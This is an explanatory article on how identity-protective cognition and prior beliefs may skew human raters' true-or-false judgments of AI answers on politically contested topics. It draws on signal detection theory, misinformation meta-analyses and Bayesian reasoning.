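# Identity-protective cognition in people who rate factual answers on contested topics

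## What raters are asked to do and what identity-protective cognition is

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep a person in good standing with their group. Psychologists and legal scholars developed the idea to explain why Americans disagree about facts, such as whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet. It matters for AI because developers pay people to judge whether answers are correct, and some of those answers concern the same disputed facts.

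A rater is a person whose job is to judge whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether bans on carrying concealed handguns reduce crime, and it answers that they do. A rater must mark that answer correct or incorrect. This rater owns guns, and so do most of the rater's friends, who all think such bans are useless or harmful. The answer is uncongenial to this rater, meaning that it goes against the position of the rater's own political side. The same answer is congenial to a rater from the other side. If raters like these two reliably return different verdicts, the verdict depends partly on who gets the task.

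### The task and the people who do it

In the simplest form of the task, raters judge one statement at a time. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of fact-checking for AI conversations, undergraduates with training in linguistics judged single claims from AI answers against supplied reference documents. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). The documents probably explain some of that agreement, since students who have the source text have little need to rely on their own beliefs about the world, unlike the concealed-carry rater, who has no such text.

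Longer answers are rarely all true or all false, so many developers use a graded scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full guidelines behind a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Raters score each AI answer's correctness from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct), with 3 for a mix of right and wrong, and tick a box if the answer contains incorrect information. They may check facts with a search engine but not a chatbot. They then compare two answers to the same question, mark one as slightly better, better or much better, or mark neither as valid, and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words.

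The comparison is a less pure measure of truth than the scale, because the guidelines rank overall helpfulness above correctness. Wang and colleagues searched the written justifications for keywords and found that about half contained a word related to correctness. In other comparisons, raters aren't asked about truth at all. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale to indicate which of two AI answers they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and picked the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. That figure concerns taste, but it shows that raters disagree with themselves quite often, so a single disagreement between a Republican and a Democrat doesn't prove that politics caused it.

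Some raters are crowd workers who take small jobs on an online platform, and others are contractors or specialists recruited by a vendor. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience in software engineering. The requirements were lower for the general pool, which would most likely receive a question about guns and crime. The guidelines tell raters to skip certain tasks, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. That rule might cover a parent asking whether to vaccinate a child, but it would not cover the concealed-carry question.

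Developers use the ratings to build a reward model, which predicts which answers people will rate highly, and then train an AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores well. They also use ratings to evaluate systems, for example by calculating the share of a system's answers that raters marked correct. A political slant in the ratings can therefore affect both what a system learns and the scores its developer reports.

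### Politics in the instructions

Published instructions mostly leave out the rater's politics. The guidelines from Wang and colleagues include no question about it, and the paper reports only where the raters live. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a long handbook for people who rate search results, says ratings should not rest on "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views", but its passages on accuracy and the rater's role include no question about what those views are. The handbook also covers AI answers. According to Search Engine Land, in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, the September 2025 edition added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results. *CommunityBench* (2026) also told its three raters to avoid personal bias, but their task was to decide which of two answers better fitted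 the profile of an online community.

An instruction of this kind has limits, because raters must still judge which questions are settled. The Google handbook tells them to look for trustworthy sources and, if they are unsure, to seek out the consensus of experts, as far as the time for the task allows. Harmful claims that contradict a well-established consensus get the lowest rating, but "reasonably debatable" claims, such as those about the relative merits of different healthcare systems, do not. The rater has to decide whether the effect of gun laws on crime is settled or debatable. Wang and colleagues' raters should generally prefer the answer that admits uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and they too must decide when that is the case. A rater could follow either rule in good faith and still find uncongenial conclusions more debatable than congenial ones.

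A few studies have recorded their raters' politics or acknowledged not screening for it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six crowd workers in Germany to label TikTok comments about immigrants, and lists as a limitation that recruitment did not screen for political orientation. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) recorded the ideology and party affiliation of its 34 raters. Both studies used social-media posts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides a much larger record for raters of AI answers, and collected political orientation "for measurement, but not for matching". Of its 672 US raters, 33% placed themselves on the left, 17% on the right and 25% in the centre. The remaining quarter declined to answer or said they did not think of themselves in that way.

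Left-leaning raters outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in that pool. The dataset can't show what difference this makes to judgments of fact, because the raters gave their personal preferences and the researchers kept politics and misinformation out of the questions they prepared.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

A rater who marks a true but unwelcome answer as wrong may sincerely believe it is wrong. The standard account of how this happens comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular one. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, is reasoning guided by a directional goal.

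People search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine them into new ones. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory about why their personality suits them to study. The student feels they are weighing the evidence, and does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state.

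Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they often accept the unwelcome conclusion when they cannot. Political slant in ratings should therefore be small where the facts are plain and larger where they are messy. If an AI answer gets the year of a gun law wrong, a quick search settles the matter for everyone. If it makes a claim about the law's effect on crime, a rater who searches can probably find a study or commentator to cite on either side, and requiring a justification of 10 to 50 words then does little to prevent a slanted rating.

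Kunda also described an objection that this research has faced ever since. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained another way: people reach agreeable conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. The gun-owning rater may have spent years reading that concealed-carry bans do nothing. A low prior belief (how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the evidence at hand) would then lead the rater to mark the answer "incorrect" without any wish to reach that conclusion, and an observer could not tell this rater from one who had such a wish.

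In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) list three unsolved questions, including how to tell motivated reasoning from other sources of bias and what triggers it. They think the most likely trigger is the degree to which information is relevant to a person's identity. Even news that coffee is unhealthy may provoke a coffee drinker less because it spoils the drink than because drinking coffee is part of who they are. But they also cite laboratory studies that found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self, so identity may not be the only trigger.

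### Why conforming can serve the individual

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, built a theory of political disagreement on the identity version of this idea. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes people selectively crediting and dismissing evidence "in patterns that reflect the beliefs that predominate in their group". This is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's place in the group. Surprisingly, the theory holds that such reasoning makes sense for the person who does it.

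*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change is not harmed by the mistake, because one person's shopping, voting and arguing have too little effect to change the climate or climate policy. But where a position on climate change has become a sign of loyalty, a person who abandons it can lose their peers' trust, their standing in the community and perhaps some of their income. Kahan and colleagues say the impact "could be devastating". The individual is therefore better off holding the group's belief, whether or not it is true.

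Holding that belief takes no special skill, since anyone can work out what their friends think without reading a study. People who reason well have the same incentive and are better at finding supporting evidence. Kahan and colleagues therefore predicted that the political gap would be wider among people who are good with numbers, and they tested this with a table of invented results from a gun-control ban. If everyone forms beliefs this way, society suffers because the public is slow to agree on facts it needs. One person can't fix this by changing their own mind, and anyone who tries still faces the social consequences.

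This argument is about citizens, and it does not transfer neatly to paid raters, who have less reason than voters to conform. A rater's friends will normally never see the rating, so marking an uncongenial answer "correct" carries little social risk. Raters can also lose the job for making mistakes. *Cultivating Pluralism*, for example, removed more than 350 people who failed its quality checks.

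There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, many quality checks only catch carelessness. In that project's attention tests, raters had to pick the one relevant answer when the others were about unrelated topics such as a Mediterranean cruise, and a careful partisan would pass every time. Second, Kahan's theory concerns what people come to believe, not only what they admit to around others. Someone who formed a belief over years of getting along with friends presumably still holds it when they log on to a rating platform. Only data can show how much such beliefs affect the ratings.

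### Which groups, and which facts

Kahan's research programme, cultural cognition, explains disputes over facts by people's group values, which it measures on two scales. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures how far a person favours a society organised by rank and settled roles over one based on equality. The individualism–communitarianism scale measures how far a person thinks people should fend for themselves rather than share responsibility for one another. The scheme draws on work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. For example, individualists value commerce and industry, so they tend to doubt that industry is dangerous. Egalitarians and communitarians suspect that commerce creates inequality, so they more readily believe that industry is dangerous.

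The worldview scales only partly overlap with party. According to Kahan and colleagues, people who are both hierarchical and individualistic tend to be conservative and Republican, and people who are both egalitarian and communitarian tend to be liberal and Democratic, but people with strong worldviews are not highly partisan. For their gun-control experiment, they used ordinary questions about party and ideology to make comparison with other research easier. They report that the worldview scales show the same pattern more dramatically. If so, a study that sorts raters by party will tend to understate the division. It may also miss some divisions, since many public health disputes do not divide people in the same way as guns and the environment. Douglas complained that the programme's notion of values sticks too closely to American political quarrels.

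Kahan and colleagues limit the theory's scope, writing that "very few facts" ever become symbols of group identity. Americans do not divide by politics over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation harms health. On such questions, people at every level of scientific understanding generally reach the conclusion that the best evidence supports. The problem arises only when stating a position on a fact signals which side a person is on.

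Whether a fact has come to signal group membership depends on place and time as well as on the subject. Hutmacher and colleagues note that gun regulation, a highly partisan issue in the United States, is far less polarised in many other countries. About 57% of the general raters in the NVIDIA dataset were in the United States and 17% were in Britain. A rater in Leeds may feel about as strongly about the concealed-carry question as about the one on antibiotics. The theory therefore applies to a given rating only if the fact signals group membership in the rater's country and the rater belongs to one of the groups concerned. If Kahan is right, most of the answers that raters see will not meet this condition.

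For the answers that do, three questions follow. How much do judgments differ between raters of different politics? Do they differ because raters want to stay in good standing with their group, or only because raters have different prior beliefs? And does expertise reduce the difference, or does it give raters better arguments for the verdict they already wanted?

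## Measuring the political shift in true-or-false judgments

A rater can be politically slanted and still match the reference labels (verdicts from experts or fact-checkers that count as the right answers) equally often on congenial and uncongenial statements. Trusting congenial statements too much leads the rater to accept false ones, and doubting uncongenial statements too much leads them to reject true ones. If these errors are equally frequent, comparing accuracy on the two kinds of statement can miss the slant completely.

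Signal detection theory, a mathematical method for any task in which people sort things into two classes, avoids this problem by splitting accuracy into two parts. A growing number of misinformation researchers use it.

### How the method separates ability from bias

In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke explain the method with a single scale of how true a statement seems to the rater. True statements seem truer on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap because some true statements sound absurd and many false ones sound reasonable. The rater has a cut-off on this scale and calls everything above it true.

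If the two groups overlap heavily, a rater will make many mistakes wherever the cut-off sits. The distance between the groups is the rater's discrimination ability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A rater can also make mistakes by setting the cut-off where they accept too much or too little. The position of the cut-off is the acceptance threshold, c.

Both numbers come from two proportions. H is the share of true statements that the rater accepts, and F is the share of false statements that the rater accepts:

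d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A person who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1, which means they can't tell true statements from false ones and accept most of both. c is positive for strict raters and negative for lenient ones. Partisan bias is c for uncongenial statements minus c for congenial ones.

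A hypothetical rater has a d′ of 1.2 for all statements, but a threshold c of −0.15 for congenial statements and +0.15 for uncongenial ones. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. For congenial statements, z(H) is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the rater accepts 77% of the true ones, and z(F) is −0.6 + 0.15 = −0.45, so the rater accepts 33% of the false ones. The same calculations for uncongenial statements give the remaining values in the table.

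| Invented rater, d′ = 1.2 | Congenial statements | Uncongenial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold c | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| True statements accepted | 77% | 67% |
| False statements accepted | 33% | 23% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 72% | 72% |

This rater accepts congenial statements about ten percentage points more often than uncongenial ones, whether the statements are true or false. The extra correct judgments on true statements cancel the extra mistakes on false ones, so accuracy is 72% for both congenial and uncongenial statements. A developer who kept only raters with good accuracy scores would keep this one and miss the bias.

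The effects cancel out only if the set has equal numbers of true and false statements. If nine in ten were true, the same rater would score 76% on congenial statements and 68% on uncongenial ones. A developer might conclude that the rater is worse at judging uncongenial statements, when only the rater's threshold for calling a statement true has changed.

The method assumes that the impressions of true and false statements form bell curves of equal width, which may not be exactly true. The formulas also fail when a rater accepts all or none of the statements in a category, because z is then infinite. Gawronski and colleagues, who used 15 headlines per category, avoided this by counting 100% as 96.7% and 0% as 3.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the invented rater's, between 77% and 67%, at the usual significance level, a developer needs roughly 300 ratings of each kind.

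Nor can a difference in thresholds show whether prior belief or group loyalty caused it.

### The average shift across 31 experiments

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, applied this method to the raw answers from 31 American experiments, which included 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. The participants were survey respondents judging news headlines, not AI answers. They were right 68% of the time and were almost equally accurate on true and false headlines. Their average d′ was 1.19, and they had no general tendency to say "true" or "false".

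When a headline suited respondents' politics, their threshold for calling it true dropped by 0.29 (95% credible interval 0.22 to 0.37, the range that very probably contains the real value), so they said "true" more often. The effect on their ability to discriminate true headlines from false ones was 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20, so it could be zero. They were about as good at telling the two apart when they liked the message as when they disliked it. The researchers found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in the size of the threshold shift.

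The average respondent therefore looks a lot like the invented rater. Sultan and colleagues graded headlines on a seven-step scale from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial, and 0.29 is the change over two standard deviations of that scale. Moving from one end of the scale to the other would produce a larger shift.

The figure may also be too low because of errors in classifying the headlines. In 16 of the 31 experiments, nobody had recorded which party the headlines favoured, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 grade all of them. GPT-4 agreed with the existing human codes 88% of the time, but any headline assigned to the wrong party would weaken the contrast and lower the estimate.

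In the six experiments that asked about familiarity, respondents were far more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it (an effect of 1.03). People probably see more headlines that suit their own side, so Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could explain some or all of the political effect. That would change the explanation, but raters would still judge the same statement differently.

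The meta-analysis also estimated what goes along with better or worse discrimination ability:

| Comparison | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|
| Higher against lower scores on a reasoning test | +0.66 |
| Respondents from MTurk against those from Lucid | +0.60 |
| Headline shown with its source against without | +0.44 |
| Republicans against Democrats | −0.42 |
| Older against younger respondents | +0.38 |
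| More against less formal education | +0.07 (not credibly different from zero) |

Researchers recruit participants through online services such as MTurk and Lucid. The gap between these two services was larger than the gap between the parties, so changing vendor might affect the quality of a developer's ratings more than changing the raters' political mix. Sultan and colleagues can't say why the platforms differ. MTurk workers may be more attentive or have more practice with such tasks.

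More educated respondents were no better at telling true statements from false ones and were slightly more inclined to answer "true" to everything, which suggests that hiring graduates would not fix the problem. Respondents with stronger reasoning ability were better at telling true from false, but they also showed a somewhat larger political shift. The latter finding is much disputed.

Showing the source helped Republicans more than Democrats, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps at all. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a larger meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found no significant difference between studies that displayed the source and studies that didn't, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Both results come mostly from comparing different experiments, whose headlines may also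 have differed.

These respondents differ in several ways from the people who rate AI answers. Sultan and colleagues included only Americans judging headlines, and almost all the experiments used equal numbers of true and false ones. They also left out political independents, while about half of the American raters in *Cultivating Pluralism* either placed themselves in the centre or gave no political position. The 0.29 therefore describes committed partisans, and a mixed pool of raters would presumably show a smaller shift.

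### How large the shift is next to the effect of truth

A threshold shift, or partisan bias, of 0.29 is hard to interpret on its own, but it can be compared with d′, which is on the same scale. While d′ measures how much a rater's tendency to say "true" rises when a statement is true instead of false, partisan bias measures how much it rises when a statement is congenial instead of uncongenial. In the Sultan data, d′ was 1.19 and partisan bias was 0.29, so congeniality raised the average respondent's tendency to say "true" about a quarter as much as truth did.

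Pfänder and Altay report that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and that uncongenial news raised "skepticism bias" by 0.78. These figures aren't directly comparable, because skepticism bias is the error on true news minus the error on false news. If a respondent marks down every uncongenial headline by the same amount, the error on true headlines rises by that amount and the error on false ones falls by it, so the measure counts the change twice. The shift per headline is therefore about 0.39, or about a third of the difference between ratings of true and false news. The political comparison rests on only 14 of the 67 articles. Like Sultan and colleagues, Pfänder and Altay found no significant effect of politics on the ability to tell true news from false.

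Pfänder and Altay also conclude that people are too sceptical of uncongenial news rather than too gullible about congenial news. This conclusion is less certain than the gap itself, because most of their studies took false headlines from fact-checking websites. Three articles in the collection instead used headlines scraped from news outlets as they appeared, and participants in those studies erred towards believing too much. The balance between gullibility and scepticism therefore seems to depend on which headlines researchers pick.

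Some experiments find a much bigger shift. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 American survey respondents to judge 80 political headlines, shown as plain text with no source. The average d′ was 0.52, and the average partisan bias was 0.66. A rater with these scores would accept 38% of the false congenial headlines and 33% of the true uncongenial ones. Raters accept false congenial headlines at a higher rate than true uncongenial ones whenever their partisan bias is larger than their d′.

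In a second study, Hubeny and colleagues had 222 respondents, mostly British, judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Here "congenial" meant suiting the respondent's view of the vaccines. Bias was even larger, at 0.90, but d′ was 1.21, so a rater with the average scores would still accept more true uncongenial statements (50%) than false congenial ones (38%). The larger bias doesn't fit well with Kunda's idea that people are less able to slant their judgments when the facts are plainer, because the vaccine statements were easier to judge. However, the two groups differed in nationality and topic, so the comparison is weak evidence.

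Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (*When politics trumps truth*, 2024) showed headlines to two samples of American adults (630 and 1,100 people) before the 2020 election. Whether a headline suited the respondent's view of Donald Trump affected belief more than whether it was true. A 2021 review had put the effect of truth at more than four times that of politics, according to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*. Schwalbe and colleagues attribute the difference to their methods. They invented their own fake headlines, such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion", hid the news sources, and used a cover story to conceal the study's purpose.

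Paid raters know that they are judging accuracy, as the respondents in the earlier studies did. But AI answers often come without a source, which makes the task more like the one in the Stanford study unless the rater does a search. Very few AI answers are as directly about a candidate as those headlines were.

Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, tested news items that were not chosen for their slant. After removing non-political and unsuitable items, the study drew 80 at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, and asked 1,393 American survey respondents to rate the accuracy of eight each on a scale from 0 to 6. For someone midway between left and right, the estimated effect of truth was 0.86 points and the effect of a congenial slant was 0.14. The shift was probably so small because many of the items favoured neither side strongly.

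| Study of survey respondents | Effect of truth | Political shift | Shift as a share of truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemm von Hohenberg, randomly sampled news | 0.86 | 0.14 | 16% |
| Sultan and colleagues, headlines | 1.19 | 0.29 | 24% |
| Pfänder and Altay, news in 40 countries | 1.12 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Hubeny and colleagues, vaccine statements | 1.21 | 0.90 | 74% |
| Hubeny and colleagues, political headlines | 0.52 | 0.66 | 127% |

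The studies use different units, so the last column is a rough guide to how far judgments shift. On typical political headlines, politics shifts people's judgments about a quarter to a third as much as truth does. On strongly partisan statements that are hard to judge, it can shift them as much as truth does or more. Politics usually changes acceptance rates by around ten percentage points, but in the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues it changes them by 20 to 30 points on most kinds of statement.

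An Argentine experiment suggests that the shift can be larger than the American averages. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 volunteers to judge 30 real statements by politicians. The threshold fell by 0.66 for each standard deviation of political agreement. Over two standard deviations, the span that Sultan and colleagues used, the drop would be about 1.3, more than four times the American figure. But each statement appeared with the politician's name and photograph, so many participants were presumably judging the speaker. The researchers also kept only people who would vote for one of the two main coalitions.

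Perez Santangelo and Solovey found slightly better discrimination on congenial statements, by 0.08 per standard deviation. Both meta-analyses also had small positive estimates, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Perhaps people know a little more about their own side's claims, but any such effect is tiny compared with the change in threshold.

### When the reference labels or the items lean

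All these measurements depend on someone deciding which statements are true. A conservative critic could object that fact-checkers lean left, and that Republicans who disagree with them are marked wrong for correct answers. This objection is serious for some of the findings above but weak for others.

Suppose every reference label were wrong, with true statements marked false and false ones marked true. H and F would swap, and the invented rater's d′ would go from 1.2 to −1.2. But c would stay the same, because its formula adds z(H) and z(F). Less drastic labelling errors do change c, though usually not by much. The finding that people accept congenial statements more readily therefore holds even if there is considerable doubt about the fact-checkers' labels. A developer could even look for the shift on questions with no agreed answer, by giving the same answers to raters from both sides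 and comparing how often each side accepts them.

Claims that one party is better at spotting falsehoods depend on the labels and, even when every label is correct, on which items the researchers chose. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both have the invented rater's ability and bias, and they judge a set in which all the true statements favour Democrats and all the false ones favour Republicans. The Democrat will appear better at telling true from false, entirely because of the set. The Democrat accepts 77% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones, for an apparent d′ of 1.5, while the Republican accepts 67% and 33%, for an apparent d′ of 0.9.

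That artificial gap of 0.6 is bigger than the gap of 0.42 between the parties in Sultan and colleagues' meta-analysis. Real sets of headlines are much less lopsided, and the meta-analysis's model adjusts for whether each headline was congenial, which should remove a good part of the problem. Some would remain if GPT-4 misjudged some of the slants, or if the false pro-Republican headlines were more believable than the false pro-Democratic ones. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation tends to favour conservative positions and true news liberal ones.

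Clemm von Hohenberg tested how much the choice of items matters by reanalyzing an earlier experiment with 24 headlines, in which Clinton supporters had been better than Trump supporters at telling real news from fake. The reanalysis used 500 random subsets of 16 headlines, all with the same balance of true and false and of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the subsets, so with a slightly different selection, the original experiment would have had about an even chance of finding no significant Democratic advantage.

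In Clemm von Hohenberg's own sample of 80 items, extremely liberal respondents rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, while extremely conservative respondents rated them only 0.6 points higher. But liberals were also more swayed by whether an item suited their politics. The false items in this sample leaned conservative, and both differences tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg drew subsets with a more even political balance.

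Balanced sets allow a fairer comparison of the two groups' abilities, but they don't obviously give the better answer. If the falsehoods in circulation lean conservative, conservatives will end up believing more of them, and an unbalanced set shows that correctly. It is hard to know, however, whether an unbalanced set matches what is in circulation. Clemm von Hohenberg collected more than 775,000 items from Google News but only 710 from the fact-checkers, and describes how fact-checkers choose their cases as "somewhat of a black box".

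An AI system's mistakes need not lean the same way politically as the stories on Snopes or PolitiFact, so the Democratic advantage on headlines is a poor reason to expect Democratic raters to be more accurate on AI answers. The AI's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pfänder and Altay found lower discernment in the three articles that used headlines as they were published instead of choosing them from fact-checkers' archives. If errors in AI answers are similarly hard to spot, d′ will be lower than 1.2, and a political shift of the same size will account for more of the final verdict.

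## Whether identity or prior knowledge causes the shift

Prior beliefs alone can bias a rater's verdicts, as critics of motivated-reasoning explanations have argued since the 1970s. Suppose two raters check a chatbot's answer that concealed-carry bans reduce crime, and one already thinks the claim is probably true while the other thinks it is probably false. Even if both search the web, find the same study supporting the answer, and judge it honestly, they can still reach opposite verdicts.

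### How two honest raters come to disagree

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Say both raters think they would be twice as likely to find a study like this one if the bans reduced crime.

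| | Rater who leans towards the claim | Rater who leans against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Odds before the study | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Odds after the study | 4.67 | 0.86 |
| Belief after the study | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Verdict on the answer | Correct | Incorrect |

The doubter moved further than the believer, by 16 points compared with 12, but stayed below 50%. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.33 would have changed the doubter's verdict. Neither rater misread the study or wanted a particular result, yet someone who saw only their verdicts and politics would record partisan bias.

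Prior beliefs don't need to be this far apart to produce the shifts that researchers measure. A rater who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should set the acceptance threshold at

c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the average d′ of 1.19 and shift of 0.29 from Sultan and colleagues, the formula requires a respondent who expects about 54% of congenial headlines to be true and 46% of uncongenial ones. The political headlines in the 2025 study by Hubeny and colleagues produced more than twice the shift, 0.66, but they require the same two percentages. The d′ there was only 0.52, and people who can hardly tell true from false have to lean harder on what they already believed. For the vaccine statements in that study, the percentages are 63% and 37%, which is unsurprising among people sorted by their view of the vaccines.

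Real people don't follow the formula exactly, but the calculation shows that ordinary differences in belief could explain the whole shift. The size of the shift is therefore not evidence of a motive.

### When it is reasonable to distrust a source

So far, both raters have given the study the same weight. They might reasonably weigh it differently, because a source is more likely to be unreliable if it contradicts what a person has good reason to believe.

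The raters might instead find an unfamiliar website that each thinks is equally likely to be reliable (right nine times in ten) or worthless (right half the time). If the site supports the claim about handgun bans, the rater who gave the claim a 70% chance should raise the probability that the site is reliable to 57%, and the rater who gave the claim a 30% chance should lower that probability to 40%. The next time they consult the site, they will disagree about how reliable it is, even though both reasoned correctly.

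Hutmacher and colleagues describe a dispute over how far this defence goes. Its supporters point out that most people hold their political outlook for reasons, such as experience and arguments they have heard, so they may fairly expect more flaws in arguments against it. Critics reply that the strength of this defence depends on how the person acquired the outlook. If a rater spent ten years choosing sources that flattered their side, their prior belief is itself a product of motive, and applying Bayes' rule flawlessly would carry the old bias into every new rating. Some critics also hold that people should judge the quality of evidence whether or not they like its conclusion. Experiments can show whether people follow Bayes' rule, but they can't show whether people should follow it.

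*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Thaler that tested whether distrust goes beyond what prior beliefs justify. Participants gave a guess they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true number was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message was reliable. Since they considered both directions equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to change their opinion of the source. In the website example, this is a rater with a prior of exactly 0.5, whose trust in the site should stay at 50% whichever answer it gives. Participants still tended to trust the messages they wanted to be true. Prior beliefs can't explain that, so at least some distrust of unwelcome sources has another cause.

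### What a comparison of parties mixes together

Most experiments on partisan bias compare how Democrats and Republicans judge the same material. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, explain that this can't separate the effect of identity from that of prior knowledge. When researchers switch information from favouring one party to favouring the other, they also switch whether it fits what each party's supporters already believe.

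One of Kahan's experiments, described by Tappin and colleagues, shows why the effects of identity and prior beliefs are hard to separate. Americans took a short test that the researchers presented as a measure of open-minded thinking. Some were then told that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. Left-leaning people tended to think the test more valid if told that believers in climate change scored higher, and right-leaning people if told that sceptics did. Loyalty to their own group could explain this, but so could their prior beliefs. Someone who has always found climate sceptics closed-minded has an ordinary reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics score higher.

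Party is confounded with values as well as with prior knowledge. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* notes that party and political values are highly correlated in two-party systems such as the United States. A person who rejects an uncongenial claim there may be defending a group or a value such as equality or liberty, and the two are easier to separate in countries with many parties. Kahan, in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups at all, and treats political outlook as a proxy for the ties that do matter to them. Terminology can also blur the distinction between identity and prior knowledge, as when the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* treats prior beliefs and motivated cognition as the same cause of partisan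 bias.

Researchers can try to measure beliefs and wishes separately, and some have adjusted for prior beliefs in data-table tasks like Kahan's gun-control experiment. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, and their judgments served as an impartial benchmark for those of participants who did know the results. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants in this research also reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and both the belief and the support contributed to the bias.

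That is probably the best evidence that both causes operate on real political questions. But, as Hutmacher and colleagues acknowledge, people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works. If so, asking two separate questions doesn't isolate the two causes.

### Identities assigned at random

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided the problem by giving people an identity they hadn't had before. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults recruited through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants online. The participants were survey respondents, not raters of AI answers.

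The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes the procedure. Participants took a sham personality test, like those on entertainment websites, and were told that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had actually assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece.

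People were assigned to Team Spain or Team Greece at random, so the two teams knew, on average, the same amount about each country. Members of Team Spain had not grown up with Spanish newspapers or spent years arguing with Greeks. If differences in knowledge were the only cause of partisan bias, the two teams should have answered alike.

Participants who had been on nonpolitical teams for only a few minutes had a lower threshold for accepting statements that flattered their own team than statements that flattered the other. No difference in prior knowledge explained this gap, so the new team identity was enough to change which statements people called true.

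This result rules out the view that partisan bias is always a by-product of what people have read. It is weaker evidence about which motive was at work. Participants may have called a statement true to support their side, without really believing it. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* calls this "cheerleading" and distinguishes it from honest doubt that people resolve in favour of their side. Both would lower the threshold. A defender of the knowledge account could also argue that the sham test supplied information, since people who think well of themselves and hear that they resemble Spaniards might infer good things about Spain. That seems unlikely to explain their answers about a count of Nobel Prizes.

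The experiment also tests only part of Kahan's theory. No participant risked losing friends or income over Greece, so fear of social consequences can't explain the result. Participants more likely wanted to think well of their own team, which is a milder form of identity-protective cognition than Kahan describes.

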